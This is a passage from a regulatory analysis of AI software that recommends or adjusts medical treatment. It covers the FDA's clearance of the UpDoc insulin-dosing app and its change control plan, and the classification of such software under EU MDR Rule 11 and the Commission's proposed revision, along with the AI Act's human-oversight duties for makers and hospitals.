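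UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared in 2025, tells patients how to adjust their insulin under a doctor's protocol. Suppose a doctor starts a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, with a target blood sugar range of 80 to 130 mg/dL and a maximum dose of 40 units. If the patient's morning readings stay around 160 and the protocol calls for an extra 2 units in that case, the app tells the patient to take 22. The company's summary, which accompanies the FDA's clearance letter, gives a default limit of 20% on each adjustment, so the first increase could be at most 4 units unless the doctor had set a different limit. The app can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can lower it daily.

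Symptoms can override this calculation. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the software may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the software always locks and gives that advice. The company says the software only records whether the patient has symptoms and does not interpret or diagnose them.

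The predicate, d-Nav, is a phone app that works in much the same way but without the conversation. The FDA cleared it for Hygieia on 4 February 2019. Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, a copy of the FDA's record, shows that d-Nav's own predicate was My Insulin Doser, which ran on the web, a PC or a Palm Pilot handheld organiser. The 2025 conversational app therefore got its class through a comparison with d-Nav, which got its own class through a comparison with My Insulin Doser.

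### What the clinician oversees

A clinician does not have to approve each new dose from d-Nav. According to its FDA record, the app can send dose changes to the patient "without concurrence from the prescriber". NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing by the body that advises the English health service on treatments, lists this among the app's innovative features. The documents for UpDoc do not describe an approval step either.

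Other companies are following the same model. In September 2026 DreaMed announced clearance of MODI, a prescription app that sends automatic dose adjustments to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as the first mobile app to send such adjustments directly to these patients. d-Nav could already do so in 2019, so the claim can be true only in a narrower sense, such as for apps that rely on continuous glucose monitors.

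UpDoc's human oversight therefore consists mainly of decisions that the clinician makes in advance and checks that the clinician can make later. The FDA's documents set out these conditions:

- A clinician must prescribe the app, and only trained clinicians may configure it.
- The clinician sets the maximum dose, the adjustment rules and the glucose targets.
- The clinician can use the portal to see the patient's readings, doses, meals and symptoms, along with the instructions the app has given.
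- Repeated dose decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- Patients with type 1 diabetes should not use the app.
- Future changes to the software under its approved change plan must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same data always produce the same dose.

Exempt decision support shows each recommendation to a clinician. With UpDoc, only the patient is certain to see a dose before it takes effect, and the patient may be unable to judge whether it is right. A poor protocol could also affect many doses before the clinician who set it notices the problem.

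Some of these conditions depend heavily on the clinician's diligence. The 20% limit is a default that the clinician can change, whereas d-Nav has a built-in limit of 20% for most adjustments and 30% for increases under one kind of plan. Even a 20% limit allows large changes over time, since three successive 20% increases raise a dose by about 73%. The maximum dose set by the clinician would eventually stop the rise, but only if the clinician had chosen it well. The portal makes monitoring possible, but the FDA's documents do not specify how often anyone must check it.

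The fixed rules partly offset this weakness, because a clinician who knows the protocol can predict what the app will do with any set of readings and check afterwards whether it did so. That would be much harder if the software could produce a different dose from the same data.

### Changes approved in advance

A software update to a cleared device requires a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker may skip the new submission if the update follows a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the FDA approves in advance. If the maker departs from the plan in a way that would normally require a 510(k) and does not file one, it breaks the law.

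UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The target range, the highest dose a clinician can set, what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar |
| Supported insulins | Newly approved products, updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, a new portal layout |
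| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, voice commands |

Before releasing a change, the company must pass every automated test and have experts review the clinical content. Imported data must exactly match the same data entered by hand. The company must also tell users what has changed.

Some of the permitted changes could affect patients considerably. A higher maximum dose weakens one of the limits on the software, and a narrower definition of low-blood-sugar symptoms could make the software less likely to lock. Changing these thresholds can change the dose a patient is told to inject even if the plan leaves the "clinical decision logic" alone, as the company's summary says. The required tests can show that the new version works as designed, but the expert review has to establish whether the new design is clinically sensible.

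The plan does not list replacing or retraining a language model. If UpDoc uses one to interpret what patients say, a new version could misinterpret statements that the old one handled correctly, even if the dosing rules stay the same. The ordinary test would seem to apply to such an update, so the company would first have to judge whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

### The evidence behind the clearance

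The FDA received UpDoc's submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared it less than three months later. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company's summary confirms that it did no clinical testing. The FDA relied instead on usability studies, software documentation and cybersecurity testing.

The usability studies involved clinicians who manage diabetes and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology. According to the FDA, the studies showed that users could operate the app without errors that might compromise safety or treatment. The published summary does not give the number of participants or their error rates. The company had to meet the software documentation requirements for a "major level of concern" because a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient. Its file included the design specifications, a risk analysis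 and tests of the app across the situations where the company expected people to use it.

There is a reasonable case for clearing such a product without a clinical trial. Clinicians already adjust insulin by written protocols, and UpDoc applies the one the clinician selects. If the arithmetic is correct and patients can use the app, a trial might mostly test the protocol. The FDA had also cleared d-Nav, whose submission included no clinical trial data.

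Researchers had nevertheless studied d-Nav in patients. Muoio, in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*, reported a randomised trial with 181 participants, which the Lancet published in the month of the clearance. But Hygieia's service combined its algorithms with a small team of health professionals, so the results may not apply to an app used without one. They are even weaker evidence about UpDoc, which has different rules and collects data differently.

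Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces UpDoc to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant that helped manage prescriptions for basal (long-acting) insulin. The trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022, and JAMA Network Open published the paper in December 2023. It ended before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of several language models that the company was reportedly using by January 2024. The trial therefore supports the general idea of adjusting insulin by conversation more than it supports the current software.

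The conversation is also the part of UpDoc that differs most from its predicate. As Innolitics points out, when fixed rules calculate the dose, the main risk from a language model is that it passes them the wrong facts. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, the rules will work as designed but use the wrong reading to calculate the dose. Similarly, the software will not lock if a patient mentions feeling "a bit off" and the agent does not record a symptom. The FDA's summary refers to comprehensive testing but does not report how often the agent makes such mistakes.

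### The company's account and the FDA's

On 25 June 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The company described a "clinical AI platform" whose agents can adjust medications, facilitate laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams. Its chief executive said clinicians could use such agents to complete tasks "autonomously on their behalf".

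The FDA's documents describe a much narrower product. They cover insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes and do not mention laboratory orders. They mention voice and chat but not a language model, so the claim to be first relies on the company's own statement. When the announcement appeared, Innolitics was unsure whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one that the FDA had not yet published. Steptoe, a law firm, later identified it as the December clearance and described the product as a fixed dosing algorithm with a language model that handles the conversation.

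The company's own example, in which the software adjusts insulin "within physician-approved parameters", matches the FDA's description. The company's wider claims may refer to functions that don't need clearance, or to future plans. A hospital buying the platform would need to know which functions the FDA had reviewed, because "FDA-cleared" applies only to the insulin software.

### Tool B and models that choose the dose

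One of d-Nav's treatment plans already accounts for carbohydrates, as Tool B does. UpDoc did not offer carbohydrate counting when the FDA cleared it, but its change plan allows the company to add that feature. A prescription version of Tool B that used a fixed formula for adults with type 2 diabetes would therefore probably be a class II drug-dose calculator, and its maker could file a 510(k) with d-Nav as the predicate.

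Other versions of Tool B could be subject to different requirements. If its recommendations were based mainly on readings from a continuous glucose monitor, the FDA would probably apply the newer regulation and its special controls. A version for type 1 diabetes would need a different predicate, because d-Nav and UpDoc are both for type 2. If the software controlled an insulin pump, the newer regulation would not cover it.

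Adding a conversational interface to Tool B would not necessarily require a De Novo request, since UpDoc's did not. Innolitics attributes this to UpDoc's narrow, well-controlled use, which is plausible, but the FDA has not given its reasons. Other makers can now cite UpDoc as a predicate for similar designs.

A language model that chose the dose itself would raise different questions. The maker could keep UpDoc's intended use almost word for word and argue that the clinician's maximum still protected the patient, but a dose below the maximum can still be dangerous. A patient who needs 20 units could be seriously harmed by 35, even if the clinician had set the limit at 40. The FDA would also have to ask whether the model gives consistent doses and how it responds to remarks that no protocol covers. Those questions do not arise for a fixed formula, so the FDA could reasonably find that the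 product was not equivalent to UpDoc. The maker would then need a De Novo request or premarket approval, probably with clinical evidence about the model's choices.

The UpDoc clearance offers little help with that evidence. It shows the FDA will accept software that changes a patient's dose without a clinician approving each change, but only where the clinician has set the rules. The FDA did not assess whether a language model can choose a treatment well, because UpDoc's language model does not choose one. Limbic's Unpacked, a language model product for therapy, has no numerical dose for fixed rules to control. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how it should evaluate generative devices more broadly.

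A US government programme may soon bring the FDA a product closer to that case. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) wants to develop AI agents for heart patients that can write and modify prescriptions, among other tasks. In September 2026 it chose three companies, including UpDoc, to build them for heart failure, and gave them 24 months from the contract award to apply to the FDA. ARPA-H plans to work with the FDA on a regulatory framework for this "new class of patient-facing clinical AI".

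UpDoc's insulin app uses rules written by clinicians to calculate the dose. In its heart failure system for the programme, such rules will instead check each action the software proposes against approved protocols before it takes effect. This check could block a drug or dose that the protocols forbid. But if the protocols allowed several treatments, the software might still pick the wrong one for a particular patient, so the FDA would need evidence about how well it chooses.

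## Which risk class does EU law give software that suggests treatment?

In the EU, software that suggests a treatment for a particular patient is nearly always a medical device, normally in class IIa or higher. A notified body must therefore check it before sale, even if the same product would be exempt as decision support in the United States. Rule 11 of the MDR determines the class. The European Commission proposed a new version of that rule in December 2025, and lawyers disagree about how much the new version would change.

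### How prescribing software qualifies as a device

The leading court case began with a French decree of November 2014. It required makers of software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to obtain a national certificate, as part of a scheme to make prescriptions safer and cheaper. Snitem, an association of medical device companies, and Philips France asked France's highest administrative court to annul parts of the decree. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device with a CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and that member states may not put further obstacles in the way of such products. On this argument, software that counted as a device would not need the French certificate.

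The French court asked the EU Court of Justice whether prescribing software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, usually called Snitem, the Court of Justice ruled that it is.

The Court held that software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a specifically medical purpose, so use in a medical setting is not enough. Software has such a purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of problems. It does not if it only stores or transmits data, names the generic version of a drug, or displays the contraindications in the drug's own instructions. The Court also held that software need not act directly in or on the body to be a device.

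The judgment concerned the directive that came before the MDR. Its reasoning should still hold, because the MDR's definition of a medical device keeps the same structure and adds prediction and prognosis to the medical purposes. The Court also confirmed that where a program has several modules, only those that meet the definition need a CE marking. A hospital's patient record system could therefore include a prescribing module that is regulated as a medical device, even though the rest of the system is not.

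More detailed tests appear in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The group consists of representatives of all the member states, with a Commission official in the chair. Its guidance does not bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but manufacturers and notified bodies use it constantly. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised version on 17 June 2025. According to Sideri (2025), in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, the revision left the core principles unchanged and added more detailed examples. A May 2025 draft of it asks five questions:

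1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it only drive or influence a hardware device? If so, the maker assesses it as an accessory or as part of that device.
3. Does it do more than store, archive, communicate, losslessly compress or simply search data?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
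5. Does it have a medical purpose under the legal definition?

The answer to the question about individual patients is no for a program that displays a standard treatment pathway for depression, but yes for Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, because it applies medical knowledge to one patient's details. The draft treats this kind of decision support as a device, along with systems that calculate a patient's chemotherapy dose.

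Under the draft, a search that uses natural language processing is not a "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose. This leaves a company little room to argue that its language model merely searches medical literature. A model that looks up guidelines to advise a psychiatrist about a particular patient would probably qualify as a device.

### No exemption for advice a clinician can check

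The MDR has no counterpart to the US exemption for decision support whose basis the user can independently review. In Snitem, the Court considered the software a device even though the doctor still decided what to prescribe after receiving its warnings. The Court's reasoning did not depend on whether the doctor could check the basis of a warning.

The two systems can therefore treat almost identical products differently. The FDA exempts software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist and shows the evidence. The Coordination Group's guidance gives software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation as an example of class IIa. A company could sell such a product in the US without outside review, but would need a notified body's certificate in the EU.

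The EU approach has the advantage that a maker cannot avoid outside review by overestimating how well clinicians will check its product. However, a maker that shows its evidence clearly gets no lighter treatment, and some fairly harmless software must go through certification.

### Rule 11 as it stands

The current rule has three parts:

- Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such decisions may cause a serious deterioration in a person's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
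- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Software that suggests treatments falls under the part about decisions. Read literally, the words "may cause" would put much of it in class III, since a wrong prescription for almost any serious illness could kill somebody. The Coordination Group reads them more narrowly. Under its guidance, the higher classes apply when a decision based on incorrect information is "reasonably likely" to have such an effect. The guidance also links the rule to the IMDRF matrix:

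| State of the condition | Output informs management | Output drives management | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |

The group describes this table as illustrative, but it greatly affects how software is classified. The guidance counts cancer as a critical disease, and the wrong chemotherapy can be fatal, yet the ranking software is only in class IIa because it informs the oncologist's choice.

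Some evidence suggests that class III software is rare in practice. COCIR, a trade association for companies that make medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products, reports finding only three such products in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices (*Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, 2026). All three are for programming implanted nerve stimulators, and they take their class from the implant, not from Rule 11. The count may be incomplete because COCIR published it in April 2026, and several parts of Eudamed were not due to become mandatory until May (Borrás, *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*).

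### Why so little software is in class I

The part of Rule 11 about decisions covers nearly everything that medical software does. The Medical Device Coordination Group comments that this part describes, in very general terms, how all medical device software works. The group's guidance gives only a few examples of class I software, such as an app that tracks fertility to help people conceive and one that turns selected symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. Neither app provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy.

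According to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), the Commission's evaluation of the MDR found that the software rules had sometimes led to "unnecessary up-classification", particularly where the software contributed only indirectly to a clinical decision or had little effect on patients. The evaluation also found that people interpreted the rules differently, so similar products could end up in different classes.

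The MDR's safety and performance requirements apply to every class, so a class I manufacturer must still have evidence for its medical claims, even though no notified body checks that evidence. For software in the higher classes, a notified body audits the quality management system, including how the company develops, tests and updates its products. It also examines the technical documentation, including test results and the clinical evaluation. In classes IIa and IIb it only samples this documentation, so a company with several similar products may get a certificate covering a product whose file the notified body has not read in full.

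### Tools A and B under the current rule

Tool A is most likely in class IIa. The guidance counts depression as a serious condition, and a recommendation that a psychiatrist considers before prescribing would either inform or drive treatment. For a serious condition, both put the software in class IIa. Whether Tool A recommends one drug or a ranked list therefore has little effect on its class in the EU, although the distinction matters a lot to the FDA.

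One could still argue for class IIb. A psychiatrist could prescribe the suggested drug and dose within minutes, which may be soon enough for the software to count as treating the patient in the IMDRF's sense. The guidance also puts software that scores a patient's depression in class IIb, because it diagnoses a serious condition, and it would seem odd for a depression score to need closer examination than a specific prescription. If the maker intended Tool A for patients at immediate risk of suicide, their condition would probably be critical, and the tool would also fall in class IIb if its output drove treatment.

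Tool B, the insulin calculator, is harder to classify. The guidance lists software that recommends insulin doses to patients as a device, whether they use a pump, a pen or a syringe, but does not assign it a class. The IMDRF puts a mealtime insulin calculator in category II, which corresponds to class IIa. If patients use the software without specialist support, the condition counts as critical and the class becomes IIb.

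Class IIb seems the best answer for Tool B as described, because only the patient sees the dose before the injection. A stricter reader could argue for class III. On that reading, the output treats the patient, who acts on it at once, and the condition is critical because an insulin overdose can kill. If the software also measured glucose and controlled a pump, it would be a closed-loop system, which Rule 22 explicitly places in class III.

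### The Commission's proposed text

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a wide revision of the MDR, which would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. The new Rule 11 is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025). It covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and is used for purposes such as diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or prediction. Such software is in class I unless its output is intended for a disease or condition in one of these circumstances:

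| Class | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| III | A critical situation "with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration" of health |
| IIb | A serious situation with a risk of causing a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention; or driving clinical management in a critical situation |
| IIa | A non-serious situation; driving clinical management in a serious situation; or informing clinical management in a critical or serious situation |

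Most of these terms come from the IMDRF matrix, which now affects EU classification only through guidance. The proposal would write the matrix's three levels of seriousness, and the words "drive" and "inform", into law. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. She also admitted that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", and invited suggestions (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

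The proposed rule seems to have lost a qualifier from the matrix it translates. The matrix has a column for software that treats or diagnoses, but the rule never uses that phrase. Each row of the table above begins with only a situation, such as "a non-serious situation", where the matrix would have specified software that treats or diagnoses in that situation. Much of the disagreement about the proposal is over whether to read the rule as if it included the missing words.

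### Would most software move to class I?

Some commentators expect a major relaxation of the rules. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that medical software will generally be in class I, whereas virtually none is under the current rules, and calls this a fundamental change. *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, by the consultancy deGRANDSON, predicts that the vast majority of products will no longer need a notified body. Osborne Clarke expects a more limited shift, in which lower-risk software moves to a lower class and software with a greater clinical impact stays where it is.

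Borrás concludes from the same text that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above, including software for non-serious conditions. COCIR agrees that class I "appears not possible". Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, so if the words "a non-serious situation" cover all software for such conditions, the exceptions cover every case and the general rule never applies. The MDR's existing requirement to always apply the strictest applicable rule makes this worse.

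Borrás and COCIR have the better argument on the wording alone. But their reading would leave almost nothing in the law's default class, which can hardly be what the Commission wanted. If "a non-serious situation" covers only software that treats or diagnoses, as the matrix suggests, then software that informs or drives decisions about non-serious conditions would be in class I. An app that suggests remedies for hay fever might be one example.

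Neither reading supports the prediction that most medical software will avoid review by a notified body. The proposal would expressly put even software that only informs the treatment of a serious condition in class IIa. Predictions of a general move to class I seem to rely on the rule's opening sentence and give too little weight to the exceptions. The dispute matters a great deal to makers of apps for minor conditions but hardly affects software that suggests antidepressants, insulin or chemotherapy.

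The proposal would make a larger practical difference to what classes IIa and IIb involve, since a product could stay in the same class but receive less outside scrutiny. A notified body would normally examine the documentation of one representative device, and could do its regular audits every 24 months instead of every 12 if earlier results raised no concerns. It could also agree a predetermined change control plan with the manufacturer, similar to the one the FDA approved for UpDoc's insulin app. Borrás adds that certificates would generally no longer expire after five years.

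### COCIR's objections and its alternative

COCIR supports revising Rule 11 but considers "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" too vague for a legal text. It points out that the wording leaves unclear whether software that "informs" must both offer options and gather information, and that much software gives a single conclusion without any options. On a strict reading, most current products would count as driving clinical management.

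Manufacturers could also influence a product's risk class by how they describe it. One company could say its product informs doctors, while another says a similar product drives decisions. The difference matters less today because products with either description need assessment by a notified body. COCIR argues that under the new rule, it could decide whether a product is in class I.

The proposal also does not make clear whether the "risk of causing" harm must come from the software's output, the disease, the surrounding situation or the actions that follow. Software usually harms patients indirectly, through what a doctor or patient does next, so a regulator who counted every remote chain of events leading to harm could put a great many products in a high risk class.

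COCIR would replace "inform" and "drive" with a question about human oversight, namely whether a health care professional oversees the output:

| Situation | Without professional oversight | With professional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | I | I |

COCIR defines oversight as a qualified professional being able to review the output in time and accept, reject or override it, or to otherwise supervise the software effectively. This includes a doctor who must approve every dose, and also one who approves none but monitors the software's performance over time, for instance on a dashboard. COCIR says the oversight must be more than nominal. It also offers a simpler version without class III, partly because hardware that diagnosed a stroke or a melanoma would only be in class IIb.

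This test is more practical than the Commission's in one respect, because an auditor can check from a product's workflow whether a professional has to approve anything. But it does not remove the drafting problem that COCIR complains about. Its proposed rule depends on whether the maker intends the output "to be used with healthcare professional oversight", and a company could add those words to its instructions as easily as "inform".

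COCIR's alternative also lowers the class by the same amount whether a professional approves each dose or watches a dashboard, although these offer very different chances to stop a particular mistake. An app that detects strokes from smartphone images would fall from class III to class IIa if a professional supervised it. That reduction makes sense only if supervising professionals catch most of the errors, which COCIR assumes but does not demonstrate. COCIR is also a trade association representing companies that would benefit from lower classes. Its proposal is still stricter than US law in one way, because software for serious conditions would need assessment by a notified body even when a clinician could check every recommendation.

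### Where the revision stands

The proposal is not yet law, so the current Rule 11 still applies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to a final text. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a summary from the Parliament's research service, lists the proposal as procedure 2025/0404(COD).

The public health committee leads the Parliament's work. It had a draft report by early July 2026, when the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of the draft's changes in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported on 3 December that the committee had adopted its position.

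RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee's version largely retains the Commission's proposal but makes certain changes. It is unclear whether those changes affect Rule 11. A few added words, such as a reference to software that treats or diagnoses, could settle the dispute about class I while leaving the proposal largely intact. The Council's position on the rule is also unclear.

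### Tools A and B under the proposed text

Under the Commission's proposal, Tool A would most likely stay in class IIa, because depression is a serious condition and the proposal gives class IIa to software that informs or drives the management of a serious condition. A new version of the argument for class IIb would remain, because a regulator could find that a wrong drug or dose carries "a risk of causing a serious deterioration". The current guidance uses the word "likely" to limit such arguments. The proposal doesn't include that word, so new guidance would have to supply a similar limit.

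Tool B would probably stay in class IIb. If unsupervised use by patients makes the situation critical, an output that drives treatment belongs in class IIb. But the proposed wording for class III covers any output for a critical situation with a risk of causing death, and does not require the software to treat or diagnose. Since an insulin overdose can kill and the strictest rule applies, a literal reader could put Tool B in class III more easily than under the current guidance.

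| Tool | Current rule, with guidance | Commission's proposal | COCIR's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: psychiatrist decides | IIa; IIb arguable | IIa; IIb arguable | IIa |
| B: patient uses it alone | IIb; IIa or III arguable | IIb; IIa or III arguable | IIb; III if the situation is critical |
| B: clinician supervises | IIa; IIb arguable | IIa; IIb arguable | IIa |

The supervised version of Tool B resembles UpDoc's app. COCIR gives insulin calculators for patients as an example of class IIb software that would move to class IIa with professional oversight. Whether UpDoc's arrangement would qualify for class IIa depends on how actively the clinician must supervise, since a portal that no one has to open may not count as effective supervision.

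## What human oversight does EU law require, and from whom?

As of December 2026, EU device law does not require anyone to check a treatment that software recommends before the patient receives it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require makers of many AI devices to design them so that people can oversee them, and hospitals to assign oversight to suitable staff. These duties start on 2 August 2028, but a pending proposal could exempt medical devices before then.

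### What the MDR asks of makers

Annex I of the MDR's 2017 text requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order. They must first reduce risks through safe design and manufacture, then add protection, such as alarms, against the risks that remain, and finally provide warnings and, where appropriate, training. If Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, could suggest a dangerous drug combination, its maker would have to try to block the suggestion in the software before relying on a warning in the manual.

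Makers must also reduce the risk of use error, meaning mistakes people make when using a device. They must consider the device's ergonomics, where people will use it, and the knowledge, training and experience of its intended users. They must tell users about any risks that remain. If the device is for lay people, the maker must also reduce the risk that those users misinterpret its results. The instructions must state any special training or qualifications that users need.

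These duties may lead a maker to involve a person. The maker's risk analysis might show that a doctor should confirm each dose, and a notified body might object to a design without that step. But the MDR has no general requirement that a human take part in treatment decisions, and it treats confirmation as one possible way to control a risk. It also has a classification rule for closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment without waiting for approval.

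The MDR also contains little about how hospitals organise the use of software, because most of its duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors. A manufacturer can write in the instructions that a psychiatrist must review every recommendation, but whether a hospital gives the psychiatrist time to do so is mainly a matter for national law and professional rules.

### Which devices count as high-risk AI

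The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and that device needs third-party assessment by a notified body. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the article with the latest changes marked.

For most software, the MDR class therefore decides whether the oversight duties apply. An AI system that is a class IIa or higher device is high-risk, while ordinary class I software is not high-risk under this article. If the proposed change to Rule 11 moved a hay fever app into class I, its maker would avoid both the AI Act's high-risk duties and assessment by a notified body. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's MDR class.

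The software must also be an AI system as the AI Act defines it, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A version of Tool A that looked up drugs in a table written by psychiatrists might therefore fall outside the Act, although it would still be a class IIa device. The boundary is hard to draw. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI omnibus, includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the kinds of AI that notified bodies may assess. A hand-built system can therefore count as AI if it does enough inference.

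The same amending law clarifies that a component used only for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. If UpDoc sold its insulin app in the EU, the app's fixed dosing rules would probably not count as AI, but the language model that handles the conversation would. Even if that model were considered user assistance, it could cause a wrong dose by misrecording a glucose reading. It would therefore be a safety component, and the oversight duties would apply to it.

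Some software that suggests treatment can fall outside these duties despite carrying the same risks. The MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without a notified body, subject to conditions, so an in-house version of Tool A would not meet the third-party condition in Article 6(1), even if it worked exactly like a commercial product. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would let hospitals transfer such devices to one another when patient safety or public health justifies it, which could make this exception more important.

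An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes triaging emergency patients but not ordinary treatment advice, so Tool A's status depends on Article 6(1).

### What Article 14 requires makers to build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy and the context of use. A maker can build them into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

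The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits.** They must also be able to monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected performance.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The article singles out systems that give recommendations for human decisions, which describes Tool A exactly.
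- **Interpret the output correctly.** The maker should take account of the tools and methods available for this.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** They must also be free not to use the system in a particular case.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of these abilities are very easy to provide in decision support. A psychiatrist can override Tool A by prescribing another drug, and can stop it by closing a window. The same abilities are much harder to provide in software that acts on its own. If a clinician stops an app that sets insulin doses, the patient still needs insulin, so a safe state may mean returning to the last dose the clinician approved.

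Article 14 requires the maker to help users stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often they may accept a wrong recommendation. The duty is unusual because it concerns the user's state of mind. A lenient assessor might accept an on-screen warning, while a stricter one could ask for tests with clinicians. Experiments can separately test whether awareness leads people to catch more errors.

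Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. It does for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for treatment. An app that changed a patient's dose automatically could comply with Article 14 if a clinician could follow what it did, step in and stop it.

### What Article 26 requires of hospitals

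Article 26 puts duties on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in professional work. A hospital that buys Tool A is a deployer, and so is a psychiatrist who uses it in private practice. Deployers must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, they must suspend its use and tell the maker and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

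The reference to authority matters in a hospital because a junior doctor may understand a recommendation well enough to doubt it but hesitate to reject it if the department expects doctors to follow the software. Under Article 26, the hospital would have to give that doctor real power to reject the recommendation. The hospital can largely decide how to do this, because the article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its staff and resources.

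Article 26 does not specify how much time oversight should take or how many recommendations one person may review. A hospital could appoint a well-trained psychiatrist and still give them too many cases to check properly. An authority could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the wording is open to dispute.

The two laws also use different terms for the people involved, "deployer" in the AI Act and "user" in the MDR. According to GMP Publishing, the joint EU guidance on the two laws explains the difference. With Tool A, the hospital is the deployer and the psychiatrist is the user. A patient at home can be a user under the MDR but is not a deployer, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

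This leaves a gap for Tool B, the insulin calculator, if it uses AI. Its maker would have to comply with Article 14, but a patient who bought the app on their own would have no duties under Article 26, and no hospital would be there to assign an overseer. A clinic that prescribed the app and followed the readings on a portal might be the deployer, depending on whether it used the software under its own authority. The MDR's rules on lay users would probably protect an unsupervised patient more than the AI Act's oversight rules would.

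### How the two laws are meant to work together

The main guidance on applying the laws together is *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, a set of answers to common questions. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) wrote it with the AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives on AI. The European Commission announced it on 19 June 2025 in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). Like the MDCG's guidance on software, it is not legally binding.

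The guidance encourages makers to add the AI Act's requirements to the systems they already have. MedNet's *FAQ on Interplay* gives the quality management system as an example. The AI Act lists at least thirteen aspects that such a system must cover, and a maker can add them, along with human oversight and record-keeping, to the one it already runs under the MDR. It can do the same for technical documentation and monitoring after sale, as long as it meets both laws in full.

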